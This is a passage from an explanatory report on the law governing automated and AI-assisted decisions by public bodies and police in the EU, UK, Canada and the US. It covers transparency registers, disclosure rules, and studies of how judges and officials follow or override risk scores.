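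Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Public bodies will usually need legal authorisation, since a benefit claimant, for example, has no contract with the state and has little freedom to refuse consent. The rule is stricter for special category data, which includes data about health, ethnicity and religion, and biometric data that identifies someone. A solely automated decision may use this data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

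In 2017, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition, although its text describes a "right" not to be subject to these decisions, which could mean that nothing is wrong until somebody complains. The Dutch authority has since enforced it as a prohibition. It fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating the accounts of drivers whom its software flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer reviews were too low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October 2026 notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has appealed.

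Under the 2017 guidelines, a body cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by employing someone to press a button. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which one organisation produced a credit score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, took the decisions.

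The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender had taken a decision, the applicant would have had to seek an explanation from the lender, which had not calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to give one.

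The same reasoning could apply to a national fraud unit that scores claims for local benefit offices. If the offices nearly always follow the scores, the unit may be taking the decisions and would need legal authority to do so. But the ruling concerned private contracts, and the Court did not define "strongly".

In September 2025, an Austrian court considered software that the public employment service had developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and help advisers choose what support to offer. The court found that the decisions were not solely automated. According to Shoosmiths, this was because the service trained its advisers to make their own assessment, and they routinely scrutinised the results, kept records and discussed the outcome with the jobseeker, who could ask for an independent review.

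SCHUFA is hard to reconcile fully with the 2017 guidelines. Under the guidelines, an adviser who reads every file carefully and agrees with the software in 95 cases out of 100 is meaningfully involved, because she has the authority and competence to disagree and uses them. A lawyer relying on SCHUFA could point to the 95 cases and argue that the score was the decision. The better answer is that agreement alone is not enough to show this, since she may have reached the same conclusion independently, but a court would need evidence of how she worked.

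### The police directive and the pending reform

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the 2016 directive for police and criminal courts, requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Only EU or national law can authorise such a decision, not consent or a contract, and that law must provide safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Decisions based on sensitive data also need suitable protective measures. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data, even when an officer takes the final decision.

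Article 22 has not changed. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would reword it as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision, a change that matters far more to lenders than to benefit offices. Member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament still had no position four days later, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

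### The UK rules since 5 February 2026

The UK has replaced its copy of Article 22. A public body may now take a solely automated decision on almost any legal basis for using personal data, if it puts the safeguards in place and the decision does not use sensitive data. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules do not apply to decisions taken before 5 February 2026.

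The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the change by adding Articles 22A and 22B to the UK GDPR and, for the police and other law enforcement bodies, sections 50A and 50B to the Data Protection Act 2018.

| | Most public bodies (Articles 22A and 22B) | Law enforcement (sections 50A and 50B) |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated | No meaningful human involvement in taking the decision | The same |
| Significant | A legal effect, or a similarly significant effect | An adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant adverse effect |
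| Sensitive data allowed | With explicit consent; or where a contract or the law provides a ground and there is a substantial public interest | With explicit consent; or where the law requires or authorises the decision |

The word "adverse" narrows the police rule in section 50A. The rule does not cover a decision by police software to take a man's name off a watchlist, because that decision harms nobody. By contrast, when software awards someone a benefit in full, the award is a significant decision because it has a legal effect, even though it favours the claimant.

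Neither law defines "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A reviewer who relies on a prediction about someone's behaviour will therefore have more to prove than one who checks a date of birth. Ministers can make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, stating that certain cases do or do not involve meaningful human involvement. For law enforcement, these regulations may amend section 50A.

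The intelligence services have a looser test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if no human has "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An analyst who has a reject button but never presses it would count as human involvement under that test, but not necessarily under the one for police or benefit offices.

The limits on sensitive data apply even when a decision relies only partly on such data. A facial template is sensitive data, so police software that matched a face and banned the person from a football ground without an officer's involvement would need authority in law. Section 50B does not specify how explicit that authority must be, so it is debatable whether the police's common law powers are enough.

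The list of sensitive data does not include criminal records, age, missed court dates or postcodes. Risk scores in criminal justice are built largely from facts like these, so a score such as Daniel's in the earlier example would fall outside section 50B, even though it could contribute to his detention.

### The Information Commissioner's draft tests

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out what it thinks "meaningful" requires in draft guidance on 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer needs authority, meaning real discretion to alter the outcome. The reviewer must also be competent, with enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. They must consider the relevant information on which the decision rests, and complete the review before the body applies the decision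 to the person.

The ICO would apply these criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in the decisions the system later produces. Organisations should keep a record of what the human did.

Human involvement before a decision is different from "human intervention", the safeguard that lets someone ask for a review afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* warns organisations not to confuse the two. If a benefit office automatically refuses a claim, the decision still counts as automated even if the claimant could have asked for a person to review it.

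Outputs that look preliminary can also be decisions. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that predicts how urgent each patient's condition is and triages patients accordingly. Without meaningful human involvement, the triage is a solely automated decision, even though a doctor will see the patient later. Using generative AI to summarise a meeting usually falls outside the rules, because the summary has no significant effect on anyone.

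An organisation's own label for its system does not settle whether a human's part in the decision counts in law. In the ICO's work on recruitment, many employers said their tools only supported decisions, but there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, infers that few decisions are truly automated from the fact that many organisations describe their systems as decision support. The recruitment findings give reason to doubt that inference.

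The guidance does not appear to be final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, a report on online advertising dated 13 November 2026, still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A court could give the draft some weight but would not have to follow it.

The draft also covers only the UK GDPR, not police work. The separate police guidance, the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, is marked as under review and still sets out the old prohibition. It describes solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. That is true only if the officers who act on AI outputs are meaningfully involved, which the number of officers does not show.

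### Canada's different starting point

Canada's Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets rules for federal departments, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The Directive covers technology that either assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer.

Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I is for decisions that have little or no impact and are easy to reverse, and Level IV is for decisions with very serious effects that may be irreversible. At Levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV people must take part at specified points, and a human must make the final decision.

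This approach avoids the sudden loss of protection that the Bristol claimant faced, but the Directive is government policy, not a statute, and departments assess their own systems. It also does not bind provincial or municipal police. A human at Level IV can still rubber-stamp the final decision, so Canada needs a way to tell whether that person was really involved.

Australia has also moved towards covering decision support, though only for transparency. *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), from the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, describes duties for organisations whose programs "make or inform" significant decisions.

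### Three officials

Three hypothetical officials, Priya, Tom and Ruth, work in British benefit offices. Software that uses no sensitive data flags claims that may be fraudulent, and each official decides whether to suspend payment.

Priya approves 200 flags an hour, or one every 18 seconds. She is well trained and may reject any of them. But she can't consider a claimant's circumstances in 18 seconds, so she probably fails the ICO's test on information, which would make her decisions solely automated. The ICO warned in 2019 that reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs may be taking solely automated decisions, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

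A reviewer's speed does not settle every case like hers. Eighteen seconds might be enough to confirm that two records have the same National Insurance number. If a flag only sent the claim to an investigator while payments continued, the flag might not be a significant decision.

Tom spends twenty minutes on each file, but his office requires him to suspend every claim with a score above 70. He has the information and the competence, and he acts in time, but he has no authority to depart from the score. His decisions on those claims are therefore solely automated, however careful he is, and his office is probably also fettering its discretion. If Tom could refer doubtful cases to a manager who had that authority, her review would count for the cases she received, but decisions on the other claims above 70 would still be solely automated.

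Ruth reads the file, records her decision and only then sees the score. The score plays no part in her decision if she cannot change it afterwards. Even if she can, she is still meaningfully involved, because she has considered the evidence before anyone stops the payment. Her position would be weaker if she switched to the software's answer every time it differed from hers. In the EU, a claimant could then argue under SCHUFA that she draws strongly on the score. A British court may take SCHUFA into account but need not follow it, because it came after Brexit.

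Ruth's method also leaves better evidence than the others. Her first decisions show how often the score changed the outcome, which nobody could work out from Priya's approvals.

The legal consequences depend on the country. In the UK, Priya's and Tom's offices may carry on if they provide the safeguards, although Tom's must also deal with the fettering problem. In an EU member state, they would need a law authorising automated suspensions. In a Canadian federal department, the Directive would cover the software in all three offices.

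### Is the UK right to be more permissive?

Supporters of the UK's approach point first to speed and consistency. The ICO notes that automated decisions can be quicker and can use criteria that organisations can audit and improve, whereas human decision-makers vary. It also reports the Department for Work and Pensions' estimate that its algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. That estimate is for fraud detection, so it does not show what the department would gain by removing people from decisions.

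A ban on automated decisions can also encourage an organisation to pretend that a human decides, by employing someone like Priya, who adds delay and cost without adding judgement. If automation is lawful, the organisation can admit to it and give people the safeguards. This is a good argument, but the reform only partly removes the incentive to pretend, because an organisation can still avoid the cost of those safeguards by calling its system decision support.

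The change is also smaller than it looks for some public bodies, because the old rules already allowed solely automated decisions where the law authorised them, as the Social Security Act 1998 did for benefits.

The main objection to the reform is that it may delay human review until after the decision. Under the old rules, an organisation without a suitable exception had to involve a person before the decision took effect. Shoosmiths argues that the reform removes the incentive to do so. A claimant whose payment has stopped may then miss her rent before anyone reviews the decision. She also has to know about the safeguards and use them, which the people most exposed to these systems are often least able to do.

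Safeguards that apply after a decision also depend on a regulator that acts on complaints. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that in June 2026 critics threatened the ICO with legal action and accused it of "ignoring" thousands of complaints. The ICO cites a government survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement. These concerns matter because the state needs people to accept its decisions, but they do not show that decisions made without human involvement are worse.

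The critics have the stronger case where a mistake does harm before anyone can correct it. For small, easily reversed decisions, a prompt correction may serve people better than a hurried check in advance. The UK rules do not distinguish between these two kinds of decision. A £10 late-filing penalty and the loss of someone's entire income both count as significant decisions under Article 22A, and a machine may take either if it uses no sensitive data. A Canadian department would have to assess how much harm each decision could do before automating it.

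## Must people be told that AI influenced a decision about them?

UK public bodies usually don't have to tell people that AI influenced a decision about them. No law specifically requires it when an official is meaningfully involved in the decision. Canada's federal departments already have to give such notice, and the EU's AI Act will require it for many high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

Besides telling the person, a government can disclose its use of AI by publishing an algorithm register, which lists the automated tools that public bodies use. It can also require officials to record in the case file what the system produced and what they did with it, so that lawyers and judges can see both.

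Daniel, the defendant in the earlier example, went to jail partly because a risk score counted a hearing he had never heard about. A journalist or charity might have learned from a register that the court used a scoring tool, and could have asked how often it was wrong. But registers contain nothing about individual people, so Daniel would still not have known that the tool had scored him, and the register alone would not have got him out. If he had received a notice, he would have known about the score and could have asked his lawyer to look into it. The lawyer would have needed the case file to find the mistake, because only the file showed which two hearings the tool had counted.

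One defendant's case file, however, cannot show that a tool overrates young men in general, whereas a register entry could if it included test results.

### The UK's register

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is the template for the UK's register, and public bodies have used it since 2022. A record opens with a short summary in plain English. The longer second part names the tool's owner and any supplier, and describes the data and the technical design. It also covers how the tool fits into the decision, how staff review its output, what training they get and how the public can appeal. The public body also lists its impact assessments and the known risks.

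The UK government announced in February 2024 that algorithmic transparency records would become compulsory for central departments. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also applies the requirement to arm's-length bodies that provide public services or deal directly with the public. It covers tools that significantly influence a decision affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Because this is government policy and not a statute, a department faces no legal penalty for leaving a tool out.

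Departments began mapping their tools in phases from March 2024, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The published records include a tool that issues energy bill rebates without an application, and one that Camden Council in London uses to find tenants falling behind on rent. The requirement does not cover councils, so Camden took part voluntarily.

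The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the announcement, but the number has grown since then. When a member of Parliament asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Ian Murray, then a technology minister, pointed to the ATRS and said that departments were adding records regularly (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

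In late 2026, however, a minister admitted that the government had no central record of the AI models it uses. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, plans to build one. The admission does not contradict Murray's answer, because a model is not the same as a tool. A dozen tools in six departments may use the same language model. If researchers discovered that the model tends to produce false dates, officials would need a list of models to find every affected tool, and the ATRS was not designed for that. An internal list could serve this purpose, but the public would learn nothing from it.

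### What police forces publish

Police forces are largely missing from the ATRS. In September 2024 the register held two police records, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a freedom of information request. The Hampshire and Thames Valley forces' record described DARAT, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse. West Midlands Police's record described an exploratory analysis of sexual convictions. The department said that the police are operationally independent and that the standard was not mandatory for them.

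The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* describes how chief officers have also made most of the choices about police AI and paid for it from their core budgets. Each force could therefore know its own tools without anyone having a national list. Researchers who tried to compile one were surprised that no single place held the information, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*. They recommended compulsory transparency rules and public registries. Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* adds that facial recognition gets most of the attention but is a small part of what the research project Probable Futures found. Some of the other tools support extremely sensitive police work.

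The planned remedy is a public registry of the AI tools in use across policing, run by PoliceAI, a national centre that develops, tests and rolls out AI for forces in England and Wales. The centre opened on 10 June 2026 with £75 million over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). The UK government promised the registry in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, and the centre is developing it with CENTRIC, a research group at Sheffield Hallam University. Police Professional reported that a first version was expected in autumn 2026.

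The registry is meant to set out what forces did to ensure a tool was reliable before using it, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. That would be much more useful than a list of product names because a defence lawyer could see, for instance, that a force had tested its transcription software only on clear studio recordings. But no statute obliges a force to supply an entry, and PoliceAI has the awkward task of promoting police AI while publishing its weaknesses.

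### Registers in other countries

The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, and some cities have their own. The national register is for citizens, their advocates, journalists and supervisory bodies. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Rotterdam's Court of Auditors examined the city's register in 2024, it could not tell whom the register was supposed to inform. Officials who have to describe a tool's risks in public must first find out what they are, and the paper cites research showing that registers can discipline the organisations that fill them in.

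The White House Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish the list. Under its current memorandum, M-25-21 of April 2025, agencies must also identify "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The inventories for 2024, which agencies compiled under an earlier memorandum, contained more than 1,700 uses. The requirement covers the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, so the inventories include federal law enforcement tools, although agencies may withhold sensitive details. Intelligence agencies are exempt, and the Defense Department does not have to list individual uses. The memorandum does not cover city police departments or the state courts that handle most American criminal cases.

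Article 49 of the AI Act requires suppliers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities to register their use of them, though it is uncertain whether this duty has any practical effect before December 2027. Entries for benefit systems will be public. Entries for biometrics, law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can open.

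Even these supervisors will find less in the secure entries, because the supplier of a police system does not have to describe the data the system uses or its operating logic there, and the police force does not have to summarise its fundamental rights assessment. Supervisors can ask for such documents separately under other parts of the Act. A campaigner cannot use the database to find out which EU police forces use a particular risk score.

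### Tracing a failure from a register entry

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues also tested how much an outsider can learn from one register entry. They chose Avola, a tool in the municipal register of an unnamed Dutch city. Avola applies fixed, written welfare rules to an applicant's data and recommends whether the person is eligible. It does not learn from past cases.

According to the register, Avola takes no decisions and the caseworker has the final say. The researchers mapped the system, mostly from its register entry, and gave the map to two city officials, two members of the municipal ombudsman's staff and two people from campaign organisations. The six added whatever they thought was missing. The researchers then used a method from industrial safety engineering to work out how the arrangement could harm someone.

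In one scenario, the personal data that Avola retrieves from government databases is out of date. Avola applies the rules correctly to the wrong facts and recommends a refusal. The caseworker could catch this, but might trust the recommendation because the software "implements the law". A campaigner at the workshop suggested that disagreeing could also be more work, because the caseworker might have to write a justification for the quality assurance staff under time pressure, whereas agreeing takes no effort. The caseworker accepts the recommendation, and the applicant loses a benefit she is entitled to.

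Her complaint then goes back to her caseworker. If the city treats each complaint separately, nobody notices that the same database has caused twenty similar refusals, and nobody asks the supplier to correct it.

The register entry revealed almost none of this. It recorded that the city had assessed data protection and fundamental rights, but not the findings. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment from the city. In response to a question on the form about how the city measured Avola's errors, staff had written that errors happen but are so marginal "that no number can be attached" to them.

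The study shows only how a check could fail. The researchers observed no wrongful refusals and found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. Only eight people took part in the project, and none was a benefit claimant or one of the tool's developers. But the finding about the entry does not depend on the number of participants. The public could read that a human had the final say but, outside the city, could not tell how often that human disagreed. The city could fix much of this at little expense by publishing the assessments and the number of recommendations that caseworkers reject.

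Fuller documents help outsiders. Journalists at Computer Weekly examined the data protection assessment for a Metropolitan Police trial of Palantir software, and *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) describes gaps they found in how the assessment dealt with surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff. They could not have found these gaps from an entry that recorded only that an assessment existed.

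### Telling the person affected

Under UK law, the duty to tell people depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires the benefit office in Leeds to give its claimant information about the automatic suspension. The Bristol office does not have to mention the software if its official was meaningfully involved. It must publish general information about how it uses personal data, but its claimant would have to find this and guess that it applied to her.

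Even when a decision is solely automated, section 50C of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets police withhold the information where necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This safeguard is sensible as far as it goes, since the suspect cannot ask for a human check himself, but he also cannot correct any facts that the reviewer gets wrong.

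Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, deployers of the high-risk systems in Annex III must inform people when those systems make decisions about them or help humans make them. If the scoring tool counted as high-risk, a French claimant in the same position as the woman in Bristol would therefore have to be told. According to the Act's preamble, the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation.

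For law enforcement, Article 26(11) refers instead to Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which is weaker. Police must make general information available, such as who holds the data and for what purposes. They must provide more in specific cases, but national law may let them delay, restrict or omit this extra information to protect an investigation or public security. Article 13 does not specifically require them to mention AI.

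Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to give notice, before a decision, that an automated system will make it or help to make it. They must give this notice through every channel they use to provide the service, including post and telephone. For higher-impact systems, the department must also publish a plain-language description of how the system works and supports the decision. An applicant who knows in advance that software will read her form can check it for errors, such as an old address, before they affect the decision.

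The United States, by contrast, has moved away from requiring individual notice. The budget office's 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The 2025 memorandum drops that requirement but still requires agencies to offer appeals for high-impact uses. People can appeal against a refusal without knowing that AI was involved, but they are less likely to argue that the tool was at fault.

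British campaigners want a rule closer to Canada's. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, Liberty asks that anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision be told and given enough information to understand and challenge it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI Bill, which could contain such a duty, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline for the government's reply has passed without any commitments.

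A broad duty to disclose AI use could produce useless notices. If every council letter ended with "we may use automated tools", readers would soon ignore the line, and they could not learn from it whether a tool had affected their own case. Notices are most useful when they name the tool, describe its output and give a contact.

### What prosecutors must disclose

A criminal defendant has stronger rights to information than a benefit claimant, but in England and Wales these rights come from general disclosure law. The defence receives the evidence that the prosecution will rely on at trial. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, prosecutors must also disclose any unused material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or assisting the defence. This duty continues until the trial ends.

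Suppose detectives run a blurred CCTV image through facial recognition software, which returns ten possible matches. They arrest the man ranked second, and the victim then picks him out at an identification procedure. At trial the prosecution relies only on the victim. The search is unused material, but the prosecution probably has to disclose it, because the man ranked first is a possible alternative suspect. The defence would also want to know whether an officer had edited the image and how often the software is wrong with images of that quality.

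The prosecutor can disclose the list only if she knows about it. The code of practice under the 1996 Act requires investigators to record and keep relevant material. If a detective runs the search on a phone and notes only the name he chose, he has not done this, and the prosecutor may never learn of the list. Prosecutors also have no general duty to disclose that AI was used. If software transcribed an interview and the prosecutor does not think this could weaken her case, she does not have to mention it. To judge that properly, she has to know how transcription software tends to fail. A labelling rule, such as California's for police reports drafted with AI, removes the need for this judgement.

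American courts have disagreed about how much prosecutors must disclose about facial recognition searches. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey prosecutors relied on two witnesses who had picked Francisco Arteaga from photographs after a search by New York police produced his name. An appeal court ordered the prosecution to hand over information about the search, including the software's error rate and the other candidates it returned. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeal court upheld Willie Lynch's conviction although the defence had never received the other photographs the software returned, because he had not shown that they would have helped him. The New Jersey approach is fairer, since a defendant can hardly show that photographs would help him if he has not seen them.

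Article 26(10) of the AI Act will require police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to document each use in the relevant police file. On request, they must also show the record, apart from sensitive operational data, to data protection and market surveillance authorities. The Act does not give defendants a copy, so their access will still depend on national criminal procedure.

### Arguments for secrecy

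Public bodies give several reasons for withholding information about AI. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* accepts that publishing this information could let people game a process, prejudice law enforcement or harm a company's commercial interests.

Disclosing some details of a tool would help people cheat. If a benefit office announced that it checks every claim above £900 a month, dishonest claimants would ask for £890. That justifies hiding the threshold, but not the tool's existence or its error rate. Many factors, such as age and previous convictions, are also hard to fake. Hiding everything can count against a government in court, as it did in the Dutch SyRI case.

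Operational security justifies more secrecy, but seldom complete secrecy. The Australian Federal Police withholds detailed use cases to protect sensitive capabilities, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026). The force still discloses that it uses AI for transcription, translation and object recognition, among other things, and that a person must review outputs before use. The need for secrecy also changes over time. Telling a suspect about a face search may ruin an investigation at first but do no harm once police have charged him.

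If the technique itself must stay secret, an English criminal court can allow prosecutors to withhold material on grounds of public interest immunity. The judge examines the material, sometimes without the defence present. In *R v H* (2004) the House of Lords held that if withholding the material would make the trial unfair, the prosecution must disclose it or drop the case.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company cannot refuse to explain an automated decision simply because its method is a trade secret. The case concerned an Austrian credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A public buyer can avoid much of this dispute by agreeing on disclosure before it signs a contract. Northumbria University's *Research on a new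 government standard to increase transparency* recommends that police contracts require suppliers to disclose how a tool works, what data it takes and how well it performs.

The same research proposes that independent oversight bodies should have a role in reviewing police tools. Cambridgeshire is setting up something similar, a panel of independent experts to scrutinise its police force's use of AI (Elworthy, 2026, *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*). Giving such reviewers confidential access answers most of the case for keeping thresholds, source code and test results secret, provided that the reviewers have the expertise to understand the material and may publish their conclusions.

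It works much less well for facts about a particular person. An expert panel could discover that Daniel's tool overrates young men, but it would have no reason to question his two missed hearings. Daniel was the one who knew that the letter had gone to an old address. A court service could keep the tool's weights confidential and still show each defendant the facts used in the score.

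## Do officials correct mistaken risk scores?

Officials often depart from risk scores, but most studies find they are bad at identifying the wrong ones. The best evidence comes from American criminal courts, where judges reject much of the advice that comes with a score, but only a minority of judges seem to improve on it. Staff on a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania did better.

A score may be wrong because of a false fact, like the missed hearing in Daniel's record, or because of a fault in the software. Much more often, the facts are right and the software works, but the prediction is wrong about that person. An official can correct a false fact by checking the file. To improve on a properly calculated score, she must know something relevant that the tool leaves out and give it the right weight.

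Risk scores are often wrong, so officials have many mistakes to correct. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, cites a study of six American pretrial tools. The study measured how often each tool gave a higher score to a defendant who later misbehaved than to one who did not. The results ranged from 64% to 73% of such pairs, where chance would give 50%. Even the best result therefore put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

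Most of the court studies concern simple points tables that judges used before 2020. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one example of advanced machine learning in real use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Judges may respond differently to newer tools, especially ones that produce a fluent written explanation with the score.

### Laboratory experiments

In laboratory experiments, researchers can use past cases where they know what the defendant went on to do, so they can count mistakes a court would never see. But the participants are usually members of the public, and their decisions have no real consequences.

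Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran the best-known experiments on pretrial scores. In the first, published in 2019, 554 people recruited online read short profiles of defendants and estimated how likely each one was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Some of them also saw a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the people who saw the score made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but significantly less accurate ones than the score alone.

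The defendant's race also affected how people used the score. In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), a later study of how people judge the risk of reoffending, participants who had the tool were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants.

In 2021 Green and Chen published a larger experiment with 2,140 participants, who had to make decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a score led participants to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, such as the harm that detention does to a defendant. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shift can undermine a policy's goals even if predictions improve. If a court introduced a score to reduce detention, for example, its judges might become more cautious.

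Other experiments have found that people are reluctant to change their minds. In a 2019 study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

In an online experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024), 292 participants chose whether to take advice on a prediction task from an algorithm or another person. They chose the algorithm more often if they could adjust its answer. But they were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, so the chance to adjust made the results worse. The task was unrelated to public decisions, and the participants had no professional knowledge to draw on.

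Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for what they call selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They received predictions of each teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert.

In the first experiment, 605 people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. In the second, with 904 people, participants were more likely to act on an unfavourable prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no such selective adherence. It took place soon after a childcare benefits scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had relied on a discriminatory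 algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to bias, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Equal trust in the algorithm and the expert also does not rule out automation bias as this field usually understands it, because people might accept both too easily.

### Kentucky and Virginia: advice that judges did not follow

Judges in real courts have deferred to risk scores much less than many people feared. In 2011, Kentucky made a risk score compulsory in bail decisions. The new law required judges to release everyone with a low or moderate score without money bail, unless they decided otherwise.

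The legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than one million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016, according to The Intercept (2020).

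Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that if judges had always followed the default, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. With judges' overrides, it rose only from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, though some released more than 70% and others almost none. A judge who rejects the advice for nearly everyone is following a personal policy, so such overrides are hardly corrections of individual scores.

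Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for non-violent felonies. The state adopted the score in 2002 to identify the quarter of these offenders with the lowest risk and keep them out of prison or jail. Offenders who score below a cut-off are recommended for diversion, meaning a lighter sentence such as probation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just below the cut-off, and so were recommended for diversion from prison or jail, with those who scored just above it. The two groups were otherwise nearly identical, so any difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than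 half of the people it covered.

Overall, the tool did not reduce incarceration, and the data showed no detectable fall in reoffending. The published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports the same two findings. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

Judges often overrode the score because the defendant was young. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance with the score would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with the 4-point rise that occurred with judges free to depart from it. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may accept that he is likely to reoffend but think him less to blame. Such an override does not correct a mistake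 in the score, and researchers who count it as a judge's error misunderstand what the judge was trying to do.

Some judges may also have known too little about the tool to spot its mistakes. In a survey of Virginia judges, only 29% were very familiar with it, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018).

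### Scores as cover

Judges may also follow a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the judge can expect criticism and, in many American states, can lose an election. A low score gives the judge some protection, because the decision followed official advice.

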